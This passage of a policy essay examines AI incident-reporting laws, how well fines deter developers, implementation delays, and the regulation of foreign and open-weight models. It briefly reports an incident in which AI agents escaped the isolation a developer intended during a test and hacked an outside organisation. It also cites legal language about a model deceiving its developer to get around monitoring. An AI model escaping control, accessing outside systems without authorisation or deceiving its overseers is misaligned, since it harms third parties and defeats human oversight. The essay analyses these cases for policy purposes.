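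- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

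The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so the first three don't apply. The last comes closer to applying, because the agents had escaped the isolation OpenAI intended for them. Goyal and colleagues conclude that it doesn't apply either, because it covers only behavior outside an evaluation. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had designed the exercise to test hacking, not deception, but would still have to prove a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

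Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Narrow definitions spare officials many trivial reports, but they also exclude near misses, which can alert regulators to a danger before it causes harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the omission a mistake.

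Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

The European definition worked better, at least once. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. (Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Perhaps the notice came later.)

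A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

Europe has its own gap, because the AI Act exempts research. The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters in October that this might put them outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the formal investigations go ahead, this may be the main legal argument.

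Both laws have trouble with a model that does damage before its release. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's computers, whether during testing or in use. Investigators could usually establish that from server logs, without waiting for an injury or estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Shortening the reporting deadline wouldn't help, because even New York's 72-hour limit applies only if the event meets the law's definition of a reportable incident.

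### When does a fine deter?

As with penalties for tax evasion, a fine deters an AI developer if p × F > G, where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain from the breach. That gain might be a few hundred thousand dollars for skipping paperwork, but it can be enormous for releasing a model early.

A developer with about $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $137 million a day. The Great American AI Act draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or 0.7% of its daily revenue. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which the developer takes in every 11 minutes. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), but even that is less than two hours' revenue.

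Suppose a new model would raise the company's sales by 10%, and half of the extra revenue would be spent on computing to serve customers. If the company skips a required review and releases the model 180 days early, it gains about $1.23 billion (10% × $137 million × 180 × ½). The table compares this gain with the maximum fine for one violation, using two of the probabilities of being caught from the earlier discussion of enforcement.

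| Law or draft | Maximum fine | Expected fine if p = 59% | Expected fine if p = 10% | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, $1 million per violation | $1 million | $590,000 | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Great American AI Act draft, $1 million a day | $180 million | $106 million | $18 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $885 million | $150 million | 82% |
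| FRONTIER Act, July text, $10 million a day | $1.8 billion | $1.06 billion | $180 million | 69% |

The first two fines would not deter this company even if regulators caught every violation. The European fine would deter it only if the company expected at least an 80% chance of paying the maximum. The FRONTIER fine is a stronger deterrent than the figure suggests, because it punishes defying an emergency order, which officials would notice almost immediately.

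The example doesn't quite fit California's SB 53, which doesn't make companies wait for a review. The law's fine is large enough to enforce a duty like publishing a safety framework, because a company saves little by not publishing one and anyone can see that it's missing. But the fine is far too small to stop a company from hiding a test result that would delay a profitable launch.

Percentage fines also have a weakness. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is a flat €15 million, which a well-funded new laboratory could easily pay.

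Legislators could let regulators take whatever a company earned from a breach, as American securities regulators can. They would also have to add a fine, because the company would still keep its gains whenever it escaped detection.

Developers may fear losing a market more than any of these fines. If European customers provided a fifth of the company's sales and one model brought in half of those, an order to withdraw that model would cost it $5 billion a year in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. Officials will be reluctant to issue such an order, though, because it would also hurt every European business that uses the model, and the threat will have little effect if developers know that officials won't carry it out.

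The formula also leaves out motives other than money. Executives worry about their reputations and personal liability, and many researchers at these companies want to avoid a catastrophe. These motives probably explain more of the present compliance than California's fine does. They are weakest at a company that is falling behind and whose leaders have persuaded themselves that the danger is exaggerated, which is also where regulation matters most.

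### Eighteen months is a long time

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. It would rise, for example, from tasks that take a person 24 hours to tasks that take 768 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. Even if the length doubled only once a year, it would grow 2.8-fold. Audits under Illinois's law also begin almost 18 months after the governor signed it.

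Some delay is reasonable. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready, and a regulator can't hire 50 specialists in a week. But legislators don't have to delay every duty equally. Developers could start reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers within a month or two, since neither requires new tests or a new profession of auditors. Congress could also fund the testing center immediately and delay only the duties that depend on it. The emergency power in the SAFE draft would take effect almost immediately, but officials would have trouble using it well if the center advising them still had only $10 million a year.

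Enforcement also takes time after a law takes effect. If a formal European investigation opens in December, it will start about five months after the Hugging Face breach, and any fine would come later. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can handle grows about 2.6-fold in five months, so the company may have replaced the model under investigation before officials reach a decision.

The order against Fable 5, a hosted model, took it offline in less than a day, but the order's legal basis was weak. Slow procedures suit fines, which can still be collected a year later. To stop a dangerous model, regulators need an order that takes effect at once, followed quickly by a hearing.

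### Foreign developers and open-weight models

California can easily fine OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. It would have much more trouble fining a Chinese company that posts a model's weights online and has no office, bank account or paying customers in the state. The EU has somewhat more power over foreign developers, because its rules apply to foreign models offered in the European market and require developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Virkkunen said the first requests for information went to providers around the world. But a developer that gives its model away may not care much about losing access to the European market.

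An order to withdraw an open-weight model also has little practical effect once people have copied it. If testers discover a dangerous ability six months after release, nobody can add a safeguard to the existing copies the way Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5.

This problem is growing as more American companies build on Chinese open-weight models. Strict rules on American developers could push more customers to Chinese models, particularly if the rules delay releases. Regulators might then have strong control over American models, but a shrinking share of the country would use them.

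Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors strong regulation in democracies, combined with chip export controls and action against distillation, to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Tighter chip controls could delay the next Chinese model if officials can stop chip smuggling, but they would not affect those already online.

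### Companies within reach

Supporters of regulation point out that even when the law can't reach a model's developer, it can reach the companies that use or host the model. An American bank that uses a Chinese model is still subject to American law. Congress could forbid the bank to use a particular model for sensitive work, or refuse federal contracts to companies that do. It could also require cloud companies to stop hosting a model that officials have found dangerous.

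Cloud companies are especially useful to regulate because large models need a lot of hardware. The parameters alone of a 400-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, fill the memory of five H100 chips, so most businesses would rent a server to run it. A few large companies own most of the servers for rent, and they have offices, assets and reputations in the countries that regulate them.

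CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. Dropping SB 1047's duties on compute providers made the laws simpler, but it also left the states without their best means of controlling a foreign open-weight model.

A determined attacker could still buy the hardware. At $30,000 a chip, eight H100s cost $240,000, which a criminal gang or a hostile government can afford, and smaller models run on an ordinary desktop computer. Rules for cloud companies would therefore keep a dangerous model out of ordinary commerce, but the people most likely to misuse it could still run it. Regulators can reliably intervene on open-weight models only before release, and for foreign models that would take an agreement with the developer's government.

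The companies at the frontier are easier to control. Only a handful train the most capable models, and the leading American ones keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their cloud suppliers control. They also depend on government contracts, large corporate customers and investors, all of which they could lose by breaking the law. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in these companies' models, regulators with enough staff and a quick way to issue orders could hold those models back for months before anyone published an open-weight equivalent. Software makers could use that time to fix the flaws such models can find, so that similar models released later would do less harm.
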